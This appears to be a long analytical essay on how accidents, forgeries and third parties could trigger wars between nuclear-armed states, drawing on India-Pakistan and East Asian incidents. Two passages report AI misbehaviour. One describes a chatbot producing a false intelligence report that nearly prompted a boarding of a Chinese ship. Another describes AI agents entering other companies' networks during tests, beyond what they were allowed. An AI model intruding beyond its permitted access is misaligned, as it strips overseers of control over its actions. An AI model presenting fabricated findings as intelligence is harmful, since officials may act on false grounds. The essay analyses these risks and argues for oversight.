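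The most alarming signal of 2019 is known mainly from Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state. He later wrote that his Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and that American diplomats needed a few hours to persuade each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Pompeo had reason to exaggerate the danger and his part in averting it. If his account is right, a mistaken belief about nuclear preparations arose without forged evidence and lasted far longer than a missile takes to fly between the two countries.

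On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile. It carried no warhead and came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, without killing anyone. India admitted the launch two days later, blamed a malfunction during maintenance, and afterwards dismissed three air force officers. No third party was involved, so any resulting war would have been accidental rather than catalytic.

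Pakistan's restraint offers only limited reassurance about future incidents, because the missile arrived alone, in a quiet month, and before India had ever attacked Pakistan with BrahMos missiles. India did so in May 2025, and a Pakistani officer who sees a single BrahMos crossing the border now has much better reason to think it is the first of many.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the massacre an Indian false flag operation. Clary notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the Resistance Front, the group India held responsible, but that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

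India then had fifteen days to establish who was behind the attack. By Clary's account, Indians debated the form and scale of the reprisal, but hardly anyone doubted that one would come. The gunmen were still at large when India retaliated. In practice, attributing an attack to a group had become almost the same as attributing it to a state, so whether the gunmen had acted alone mattered little to the outcome.

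Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, two of them in cities in Punjab long associated with anti-Indian groups. It avoided military targets and called the attack "non-escalatory". Pakistani forces shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Pakistan claimed six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four.

That night, according to India, Pakistan fired drones and missiles at fifteen places in western and northern India. On the morning of 8 May, Indian drones attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, including one at Lahore. A similar exchange followed on the night of 8 May.

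The fighting peaked on the night of 9 May. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. Clary judges that the night was so confusing that neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate. A ceasefire took effect on the evening of 10 May. By then, the fighting had probably killed fewer than 200 people.

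### Drones that nobody admitted sending

For two days India retaliated against drone raids that Pakistan's military spokesmen denied until the last night of the conflict. Clary found ample evidence that Indian guns and missiles fired at something on the nights of the alleged raids, but no contemporaneous pictures of drone wreckage in India on the mornings of 8 and 9 May. Because of the denial, many Pakistanis saw India's strikes of 8 May as fresh aggression. Even those who believed India may have thought strikes on Lahore and Karachi a disproportionate response to raids on small Indian cities.

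Conditions were very favourable for a militant group imitating a state's drone attack, but only up to a point. No such group could have sent the several hundred drones that India counted. It could have launched two or three from a field near the border, and India would have added them to the total. Those drones would have changed the course of events only if they had hit something important, such as a crowded hospital or a nuclear plant. Sahar Khan warns of a related danger, in which a drone blamed on the wrong side triggers automated air defences and the exchange escalates beyond what either government intended.

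The drones were often crude. Indian newspapers reported that Pakistan hid its attack and surveillance drones among swarms of basic ones, which cluttered Indian radar and drew fire. India used Israeli-made Harpy and Harop munitions, which circle in search of radar signals and dive on the source, a method that predates modern AI by decades.

The clearest claim about AI is an Indian officer's statement, relayed in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), that the army used an AI targeting system with an accuracy of 94%. Nazir and Imtiaz take this to mean that about one strike in seventeen could be wrong. If so, the chance of at least one mistake among twenty targets would be about 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰). But the figure may describe how accurately the software sorts signals, with officers reviewing the results before anyone fires. Most of the twenty or so sites that India is known to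 have attacked were buildings and air bases whose positions had been public for years. AI would help more with mobile radars and launchers, but there is no public evidence of what it contributed there.

### Forgeries, rumours and nuclear sites

Synthetic audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert circulated after the Indian strikes of 10 May. It is the closest case in the record to the forgery that Johnson feared. Nazir and Imtiaz say it spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it. They do not show that anyone in either government believed it or acted on it, and Clary's account doesn't mention it.

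Broadcasters and officials, as well as forgers, spread false or unsupported claims. Indian television channels falsely reported the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi. In the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian territory. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching its own missiles, or may have misread signs of the Indian attack that came within the hour. The second explanation is more worrying because it would mean that Pakistan's military leaders came to believe something false without anyone forging evidence.

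The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has withdrawn a claim about the use of AI in the conflict. In November 2025 it reported that China had used fake accounts to spread AI-made images of wrecked Rafales, the French fighters flown by India. The original text, as quoted by ThePrint, credited French intelligence and said that China wanted to promote its own J-35 fighter. China rejected the report as false, according to Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict*. The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) then removed the references to AI images, the J-35 and French intelligence. The corrected report says that China spread mislabelled photographs and video-game clips to help sell a different fighter, the J-10. Many news reports still carry the earlier version. Both versions describe an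 attempt to win export orders, not to make India and Pakistan fight.

Social media users claimed that India had bombed Kirana Hills, a site near Sargodha that analysts associate with Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that radiation was leaking. India's air force denied hitting the site. In May 2025, Clary thought the evidence was minimal. At least one of the circulating videos came from another conflict.

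In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, gave a different account. He said an Indian Harop ran low on fuel after failing to find a radar and struck the hills by accident, according to the New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Kirana Hills Strike*, says only that this may have happened. Pakistan had kept quiet about the site for more than a year, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026).

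Fact-checkers had been right about the video, but the rumour had some basis. An outside government that dismissed the story because of the fake evidence would have missed an explosion near a nuclear site. Chauhan's statement does not establish that the Harop hit a weapons store. Sushant Singh points out in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) that Pakistani officers would have had to interpret the impact while other attacks were still under way, and that the strike could have looked like the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces.

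Chauhan blamed fuel, not software. Clary thinks Pakistani crews may have switched off their radars to hide from such weapons. That is one possible cause, because a Harop would then have had no signal to follow. If so, a sensible Pakistani precaution and a limited Indian mission together put a warhead on the hill, and inadvertent escalation can start this way.

Nur Khan raised similar fears because the base is in the same military district as the nuclear planners of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, although their offices are more than a kilometre away. Clary concludes that India may have been knocking on doors but was still "several doors away" from the nuclear one. Indian media reported that messages intercepted by India suggested Pakistan feared its command system would be attacked next. That report comes from one side, but if it is accurate, Pakistan had begun to draw the conclusion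 India did not want it to draw.

### China's part

In July 2025 Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of India's army, said that China had given Pakistan "live inputs" on Indian deployments during the conflict. As evidence, he said that Pakistani officers had shown in talks with India's military that they knew which Indian units were ready for action. Pakistan denied receiving such help.

According to Arab News' *China 'leveraged' May India–Pakistan war to showcase weapons*, both Beijing and Islamabad rejected the allegation, but TRT World reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied it. The commission repeated India's claim but did not confirm it independently.

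India's allegation is plausible but unproven. Pakistan could have learned about Indian units from its own radars and informants, or from satellite pictures bought before the fighting. The Belfer Center's *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes Chinese weapons as part of a package that includes information sharing and data networks. A Pakistani pilot using it would benefit from Chinese technology whether or not anyone in China was helping that night.

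Help of this kind would not make China a catalyst, because the crisis had begun before China had any role. The commission itself said Beijing might not have instigated the conflict but had used it to test and advertise its arms, as quoted in The Wire's *Pakistan's military success over India in its four-day clash showcased Chinese weaponry*. Shaikh, writing for a Pakistani think tank, argues that even this exaggerates China's involvement, because a supplier does not direct its customer's strategy.

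China could still have prolonged the fighting without meaning to. India's losses on 7 May gave its air force a strong reason to attack Pakistan's air defences, which it did on each of the next three days. If Chinese data contributed to those losses, it also contributed to the reprisals. India had to fight Pakistan without knowing how much China could see, which was the closest the conflict came to involving all three countries.

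### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "none of our business". The next day he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that dramatic escalation was highly probable. CNN reported that alarming intelligence had changed the administration's position, but did not say what the intelligence was. Clary's reconstruction shows that the call came before the worst night of the conflict, so the strikes on air bases cannot have prompted it. Clary suggests that American analysts may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons.

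Pakistan has sometimes made nuclear preparations that it seems to have meant mainly for the United States to see. If it did so again in May 2025, it was using what Narang calls a catalytic posture, long after he thought Pakistan had given it up. The clearest public hint came on the morning of 10 May, when Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said there was no such meeting. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief between the two statements or shortly before them, and Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call.

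Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 that morning, according to an Indian timeline. The call went unanswered because, India says, the officer was in meetings. They spoke briefly at 1:15 p.m. and agreed to a ceasefire at 3:30. The roughly six hours between the first call and the agreement were quick for diplomacy, but about sixty times as long as a missile takes to fly between the capitals.

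President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and said the United States had mediated it. In 2026 he told Congress that the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" without American efforts. India insists that the two armies arranged the ceasefire between themselves. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) argues that Trump had a point about the American role. There is no public evidence for his stronger claim that American efforts averted a nuclear war. Clary gives the United States a major part in the ceasefire, alongside military pressure on Pakistan and each side's wish to stop.

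An outside power that can talk to both sides may be the best defence against another outsider who wants them to fight. That defence depends on the power paying attention, and on 8 May the United States was still proposing to stay out.

McClafferty's interviews with 30 experts, former officers and former diplomats suggest that people in both countries thought they could control the escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. She argues that this confidence encouraged them to take larger conventional risks. Most of her interviewees did not make the decisions, and all spoke after the crisis had ended safely. Still, Singh reaches a similar view from participants' public statements, including Chauhan's remark that the military had a free hand. He adds that the hotline reportedly failed at critical moments. If leaders conclude from May 2025 that they can bomb a nuclear-armed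 neighbour's air bases and stop when they choose, the next crisis will start from a higher level of violence.

### Since the ceasefire

*The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare 2025) records that the ceasefire broke down within hours and then held. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. India's government called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan, though many observers had expected it to after its threats in May. The episode gets less attention than Pahalgam because so little followed, but omitting failed provocations from the record would make provocation seem more likely to trigger a conflict than it is.

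On 18 July 2026 Indian media reported a firefight of about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control, where India said its soldiers had stopped militants from crossing. The broadcaster NDTV called it the first major breach since May 2025, according to Куницына (2026), *На участке линии разграничения Индии и Пакистана произошла перестрелка*. The militants' action was much like the triggers of earlier crises, but smaller in scale.

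Pakistan has also been fighting on its Afghan border. Its air strikes in Afghanistan in June 2026 killed 36 civilians, according to the Afghan foreign ministry. Pakistan said it was targeting militants, and India condemned the strikes as a "blatant act of aggression", The Week reported in *'Blatant act of aggression': India condemns Pakistan's air strikes in Afghanistan* (2026). Pakistan often accuses India of backing the militants who attack it, which India denies. A group that wanted a war between the two could provoke Pakistan instead of India, since Pakistan's government is as ready as India's to suspect its neighbour.

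The India–China frontier has produced fewer crises of this kind. More than twenty soldiers died in a clash there in 2020, most from blows, falls and cold, and nobody fired a gun. No militant group has regularly attacked across the frontier, and the two armies' standoffs have lasted months, leaving time to talk. Both sides are still preparing for another standoff. In November 2026 India landed a heavy transport aircraft at Nyoma, an airfield near the frontier more than 4,000 metres above sea level (Rana, 2026, *What IAF's Gajraj landing at Nyoma, the border with China, means*).

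### Reading a short record

Since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they have had six serious crises, in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Five began with attacks by militants using rifles and explosives. The exception was 1999, when Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory and Pakistan at first claimed they were Kashmiri fighters.

India's response to terrorist attacks has become more forceful. It massed troops but did not attack in 2001–02, and it did not use force after Mumbai. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the Line of Control for one night, in 2019 it bombed one site, and in 2025 it struck about twenty. India intends this to deter Pakistan from sponsoring attacks, and it may deter Pakistan's army. But it encourages any group that wants a war, because the group can now expect the same massacre to provoke a larger one. AI had no part in this change,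 which has probably done more than any forgery so far to make unwanted wars possible.

Public evidence shows AI in only one of the six crises, that of 2025. It was used to aid targeting, with unknown effect, and to make forgeries that no leader is known to have believed. It played no part in starting the crisis. This record is a poor guide to what present tools could do, because the software available in May 2025 is already far out of date.

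None of the six crises became nuclear, but six is a small sample. If each carried the same independent chance, p, of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would be (1 − p)⁶, which is 94% if p is 1% and 53% if p is 10%. Even if p were 39%, all six would pass without nuclear use about one time in twenty. The record rules out very high risks, but it is consistent with both a negligible risk and one that nobody would accept. The crises also differed from one another, and the weapons and scale of the fighting in 2025 had little in common with those of 2008.

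The list of near misses is also incomplete. Investigators publicly named the hoax caller only after a year, and a senior Indian officer spoke of a munition hitting Kirana Hills only after fifteen months. Pompeo waited almost four years to describe the nuclear scare of 2019. Governments may still be keeping other episodes secret, including any in which a forgery worked for a few hours before someone caught it.

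## The record of incidents in East Asia and between the United States and China

East Asia has no equivalent of the militant groups that start most crises between India and Pakistan. Since 2018 the false or misleading signals there have come from an emergency office, a broadcaster, Russian military hackers, a South Korean president and a graduate student. An American intelligence analyst produced another in the Middle East, about a Chinese ship. None of these incidents led to fighting. The table covers the same four questions for these incidents as for the South Asian crises.

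| Incident | Possible third party | Signal | Time to check | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018, Hawaii and Japan | None | Public alerts of a missile | 38 minutes in Hawaii, five in Japan | Military sensors showed no launch |
| February 2018, Winter Olympics | Russian military intelligence | Malware that looked North Korean | Weeks | Little damage, and talks between the Koreas |
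| October 2024, Pyongyang | South Korea's president, as an ally of the United States | Drones dropping leaflets | Days to blame Seoul, 20 months for a verdict on the motive | North Korea did not fire |
| September 2025 to January 2026, Kaesong | Three South Korean civilians | Two crashed drones | About a month | North Korea only protested, and Seoul investigated |
| Spring 2026, Middle East | None | A chatbot's error in an intelligence report | Unknown, but a ship is slow | Officials checked the report just before the boarding |

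### Two false missile alerts

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had begun an unannounced exercise by playing a recording that imitated a call from the American military's Pacific Command. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had heard the sentence but not the word "exercise". His colleagues in the room had understood that it was an exercise.

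Three days later Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, told users of its website and app that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. A staff member had made a mistake with the alert equipment, and NHK corrected the alert within five minutes.

A missile would take about 27 minutes to coast the 7,400 kilometres from Pyongyang to Honolulu, so people in Hawaii could have inferred from the lack of an explosion that the alert was false about ten minutes before the state corrected it. The alert could not have caused a nuclear launch by itself, because the American military has its own satellites and radars, which showed no missile, and the people who believed the warning did not control any nuclear weapons.

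A war could have started only indirectly. President Trump had boasted eleven days earlier that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's, so a North Korean officer who saw Americans running for shelter might have suspected that Washington was preparing its public for an attack. Nothing suggests that anyone in Pyongyang thought so. Such a war would also not have been catalytic, because no outsider was involved.

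The recording is the detail most relevant to AI, because a trained officer believed a voice claiming to be the military's even though the supervisor had not set out to deceive anyone. Synthetic speech would make that kind of call easier to fake. Even so, the likely result would be a frightened public, because an emergency office is outside the nuclear chain of command.

### A false flag at the Olympics

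On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the Games' website and the stadium's wireless network, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians restored the systems by the next morning. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some analysts initially suspected North Korea or China.

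The attack program's resemblance to North Korean software was deliberate. Programs carry traces of the tools that built them, and the traces in one of its files matched an earlier North Korean program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed that these traces did not fit the rest of the file and announced in March 2018 that somebody had forged them. American officials had already told reporters in February that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

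This is a clear case of one state imitating another in East Asia, and Baliga and colleagues use it to illustrate mimicry. It is weaker evidence of an attempt to start a war. Olympic officials had barred Russia from competing under its own flag because of doping, and revenge for the ban explains the choice of target better than a wish to see the Koreas fight. An attacker seeking a war would also have picked a better moment. Kim Jong Un's sister was in the stadium as a guest, and the two Koreas' athletes marched in together. The South Korean government wanted the talks to succeed and had good reason to doubt that North Korea would sabotage the ceremony.

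The same malware would have been more dangerous if it had disabled a South Korean military network during an exchange of artillery fire. Seoul would have expected a North Korean attack and needed to know within hours who was responsible, whereas Kaspersky's investigation took about a month. AI tools that write and analyse code could shorten such investigations, but they could also help a forger avoid the mismatch that exposed this forgery.

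### Who sent drones over North Korea

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, vaguely denied it, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the charge. *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, an Associated Press story (Kim, 2026), reports that tensions rose sharply but no clash occurred. North Korean state media reported that artillery units near the border had orders to be ready to fire, and North Korea blew up stretches of road linking it to the South.

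The accusation was true. In June 2026 a Seoul court found that President Yoon Suk Yeol had ordered the drone flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he declared on 3 December 2024 and parliament overturned within hours. The judges said the defendants had hoped for "an armed provocation, such as a local conflict", or at least a security crisis (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case*, 2026). Yoon's lawyers argued that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south that year.

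On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut former South Korean president Yoon's sentence to 23 years. It ruled that "benefiting the enemy" requires actual harm to the country's military interests, a narrower reading than the lower court's. But it agreed that the plan was meant to trigger North Korean provocations, and called it "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Two courts have therefore found that the leader of an American ally tried to provoke a nuclear-armed state for domestic political reasons.

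Between the two Koreas, the drone flights were an ordinary provocation by one side. They become catalytic when the United States is included, because it keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and is bound by treaty to defend it. If North Korea had shelled a South Korean base in reply, Washington would have had to respond to what looked like unprovoked aggression while South Korea's defence ministry refused to say whether it had sent the drones.

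Most of the theory does not cover Yoon's motive. The provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model wants its own side to fight and the rival to back down, whereas Yoon wanted North Korea to respond with limited violence, though he could not control how violent the response would be. North Korea correctly identified who had sent the drones and still did not fire, which supports Fromkin's objection that a provocation fails if its target declines to respond. Its reasons are unknown, but it was sending troops to fight for Russia at about that time, which may have made a second conflict unattractive.

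North Korea protested about drones again on 9 January 2026, and this time civilians had sent them. A South Korean military and police task force found that three people had launched drones from Ganghwa island on 27 September, 16 November and 22 November 2025, and on 4 January 2026. The first and last drones crashed in North Korea, while the two November drones flew over the border city of Kaesong and returned, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the verdict (2026).

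The three were a graduate student surnamed Oh and two officials of a drone manufacturer. In September 2026 a Seoul court gave them suspended sentences of six to eight months, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean student, drone company officials get suspended terms over cross-border flights* (2026). Prosecutors had sought five years for Oh. The court acquitted all three of aiding the enemy, partly because nobody could prove that the drones had carried a memory card with flight data. It convicted them of flying drones weighing over two kilograms without reporting them first, according to The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026).

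Prosecutors said the drones were filming facilities around Kaesong, and Edaily's *북한에 무인기 날린 대학원생, 1심 징역형 집행유예* (2026) lists financial gain among the alleged motives. If that is right, the flights came close to unintended catalysis by a non-state group, because three people with a commercial product created a military dispute between two states without wanting one.

It is less clear how private the venture was. Oh had once worked on contract in Yoon's presidential office, and a headline on the South Korean news site Pressian (2026) describes him as a collaborator in military intelligence operations against the North. North Korea therefore had to work out whether the act was private or encouraged by part of a government, much as India does with militant groups.

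The 2024 flights also made the later ones harder to explain. Seoul's defence minister had denied an operation he had helped to run, so North Korea had little reason to believe a South Korean denial in January 2026. The task force's findings and the trial were more persuasive than a denial because they named the culprits, but the findings took about a month. In the Baliga model's terms, South Korea's army had become the most likely suspect for any drone over North Korea, so anyone else who launched one could expect North Korea to blame the army. No public evidence suggests that AI mattered in either case.

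### The Chinese ship

The clearest known example of an AI error setting forces in motion against a nuclear-armed power happened outside East Asia. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, six days before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington.

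CNN's four sources are anonymous. Two said armed Americans were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

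The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and that the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

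Nobody has said publicly which chatbot it was, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions. Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst did, but CNN's report says other officials did.

If a war had followed, it would have been accidental rather than catalytic, because no outsider took part and nobody forged anything. But a deliberate deception would have to pass through the same people and procedures, and most of them failed to stop this error.

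Having several people review a report may add little protection if the later readers trust the first. Suppose four people handle a report, and each would spot a false one 70% of the time by checking the raw evidence. If all four check it independently, a false report gets past them only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If the last three look only at the format and trust the first reader, it gets through 30% of the time.

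The mixture of sources could also mislead readers. One chatbot had interpreted both the public records and the intercepts, so a single error could corrupt the conclusion. Readers who see both cited might assume that they are independent checks, like two kinds of sensor in a missile-warning system.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for the failure. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day and cannot hide from a navy already following it. The United States would have lost almost nothing by waiting a day, which is not true when responding to a missile. The aircraft took off anyway, so having time to verify a signal does not guarantee that anyone will use it. This weakens the reassuring argument that governments could take days to examine forged videos and satellite images.

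It is much harder to say how close the two countries came to war. Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating.

An earlier case suggests that they might well have stopped. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious but did not fight. No AI was involved in the false intelligence. But China's navy is far stronger now, and a sudden armed boarding during a war leaves less room for diplomacy than an agreed search in port.

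Intelligence errors of this kind may be fairly common. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar AI mistakes had occurred elsewhere in the American intelligence agencies, and pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to give three million staff access to leading models at every classification level. Different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, and they have no single standard for checking the results.

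Oversight has grown more slowly than use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the proper use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. After CNN's story, the senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate. They also asked about a strike at Minab in Iran, for which an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated maps. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they argue for particular care when intelligence may prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". The letter relies on press reports and does not independently confirm either failure.

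The chatbot had no connection to nuclear weapons, so a rule that keeps AI out of launch decisions would not have covered it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear-related decisions. It recommends that nuclear-armed states examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear command network. A review of the command network alone would miss cases like that of the ship.

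A third party could try to cause such an error deliberately. Private companies write ships' manifests, and much other shipping information is public, so an outsider could plant a false record for an analyst's software to find. Outsiders already use AI to study naval movements. Schuler notes that Anthropic, an American AI company, stopped an Iran-linked user who was using its models to compile targeting material on the US Navy. The deception could still be exposed if somebody compared the false record with other evidence, as somebody eventually did in this case.

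Frank Bradley, the admiral who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was eroding leaders' trust in digital information. He said his own staff had made deepfakes that outsiders probably could not have recognised, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. In the ship incident, by contrast, officers trusted a false report too readily.

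### A trigger without a state author

Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents from 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered other companies' networks during routine internal tests. No government had ordered the intrusions, and the engineers had not intended them. If an agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese defence network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators would trace it to the United States and could reasonably take it for an American operation. They would find Washington's truthful denial hard to believe. This would be unintended catalysis with a company as the third party, and deterrence could not prevent it because nobody would have decided to attack. The known incidents involved companies, and the laboratories disclosed them, so they show that such intrusions can happen but not that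 one would set off a military response. Biddle thinks the industry's talk of rogue AI distracts from dangers under human control, such as the false report about the ship.

### Allies and North Korea as catalysts

The most important precedent for catalysis in East Asia is the Korean War. In 1950 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first leader, obtained Soviet and Chinese consent to invade the South. He wanted to unify Korea quickly, not to make the United States and China fight. But American forces came to South Korea's defence and advanced towards the Chinese border, and China sent in its army that October. The United States, which had nuclear weapons, and China, which did not, fought each other for almost three years. North Korea had drawn them into a war that neither had planned at the start of 1950.

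Alliances, including some without the United States, now connect the region's disputes more formally. North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961 and signed one with Russia in 2024. China leaves it unclear whether it would help North Korea in a war that North Korea started.

A small attack on South Korea could draw the United States and China into a war. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive and involved aircraft as well as artillery. American leaders spent days on the telephone persuading Seoul to do less. If they had failed, South Korean aircraft might have hit bases deep in the North, and North Korea could have retaliated against Seoul or American bases. If American forces had then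 advanced north, China would have had to decide, as it did in 1950, whether to intervene.

Japan could draw the United States into a conflict with China over Taiwan or over the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Washington says its defense treaty with Japan covers the islands. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. The next month Japan accused Chinese fighters of aiming their radar at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa, while China accused the Japanese aircraft of disrupting its training. A pilot cannot know whether a radar lock is a warning or the last step before a missile launch. Tokyo's account of such an encounter would help shape Washington's.

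Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States, but an incident between its coast guard and Chinese boats could still involve the United States. In February 2024, two Chinese fishermen drowned near the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen when their speedboat capsized during a chase by Taiwan's coast guard. China increased its patrols, and the two sides reached a settlement that summer. A political act could be more serious because Chinese law threatens force if Taiwan secedes, so a forger might fake a declaration of independence by Taiwan's president. Thousands of officials and journalists could immediately confirm or deny a public declaration, so the fake would probably fail, but a forged secret order would be harder to disprove.

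North Korea's leaders could also act as a catalyst deliberately, by starting a limited fight to force China to support them. They might do this if they believed that China could not let their state collapse. They would be risking their own survival, and China might prefer to replace them. The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 suggests that a miscalculation about what the patrons will do is more plausible than a plan to make them fight.

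Powerful allies often prevent this sort of war. Washington restrained Seoul in 2010, and in the 1950s it made Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, agree not to attack the mainland without American consent. American ambiguity about defending Taiwan serves a similar purpose, because a government in Taipei that cannot count on American help has reason to be careful. This kind of restraint works only if the patron learns of an ally's plans in time. Yoon's drones show that an ally may hide what it is doing, even from most of its own government.

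AI could make restraint harder if it shortens the time between an ally detecting a threat and responding to it. South Korea plans to strike North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent, so faster targeting software would leave Washington less time to urge restraint. Shared intelligence creates another difficulty, because if Seoul, Tokyo and Washington all receive the same mistaken report, they may treat their agreement as independent confirmation. IANS observes that partners' confidence in shared systems will depend partly on whether they can independently check AI-generated assessments.

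### From one front to two

The 1950 war also raised tension over Taiwan within days. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and on 27 June President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, saying he wanted to stop either side from attacking the other. China, which had been preparing to invade Taiwan, saw this as American intervention in its civil war. The fleet's arrival helped prevent a battle over Taiwan, but it gave Beijing another reason to regard the fighting in Korea as a threat to China.

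A war over Taiwan could spread to Korea today through shared bases. The United States could use its aircraft in Japan and South Korea, so China would have a reason to strike their airfields. That would be an attack on Japanese or South Korean soil, and if China struck South Korea, North Korea would border a country at war with its Chinese ally. South Korea could try to stay out by refusing to let American aircraft fly from its territory, but this would work only if China believed the refusal.

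A conflict could also spread through opportunism. With American forces busy near Taiwan, North Korea might think it could seize an island or shell the South at little risk. China might encourage that as a diversion, or might try hard to prevent it, since a Korean war would bring more American forces to its border. Conversely, a war in Korea might persuade Chinese leaders that they had a rare chance to take Taiwan. But it would also put American and Japanese forces in the region on alert, making a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

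A nuclear missile fired at North Korea from a silo in the American Midwest would normally fly over Russia, and Russian radar operators would have to judge within minutes where it was going. The United States could avoid that route by using submarines or bombers, and would have a strong reason to do so.

North Korea could also enter a war over Taiwan by mistake. American reinforcements would arrive at bases in Japan, and perhaps South Korea, that also support plans to defend the South. North Korea, whose policy allows it to use nuclear weapons first, could mistake bombers and ships gathering to fight China for preparations to attack it. Software trained on past American exercises might flag the same movements as preparations for an invasion. Washington could reassure Kim Jong Un by telling him where the forces were going, but that would risk revealing its plans to China.

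## Wargames, model simulations and expert forecasts

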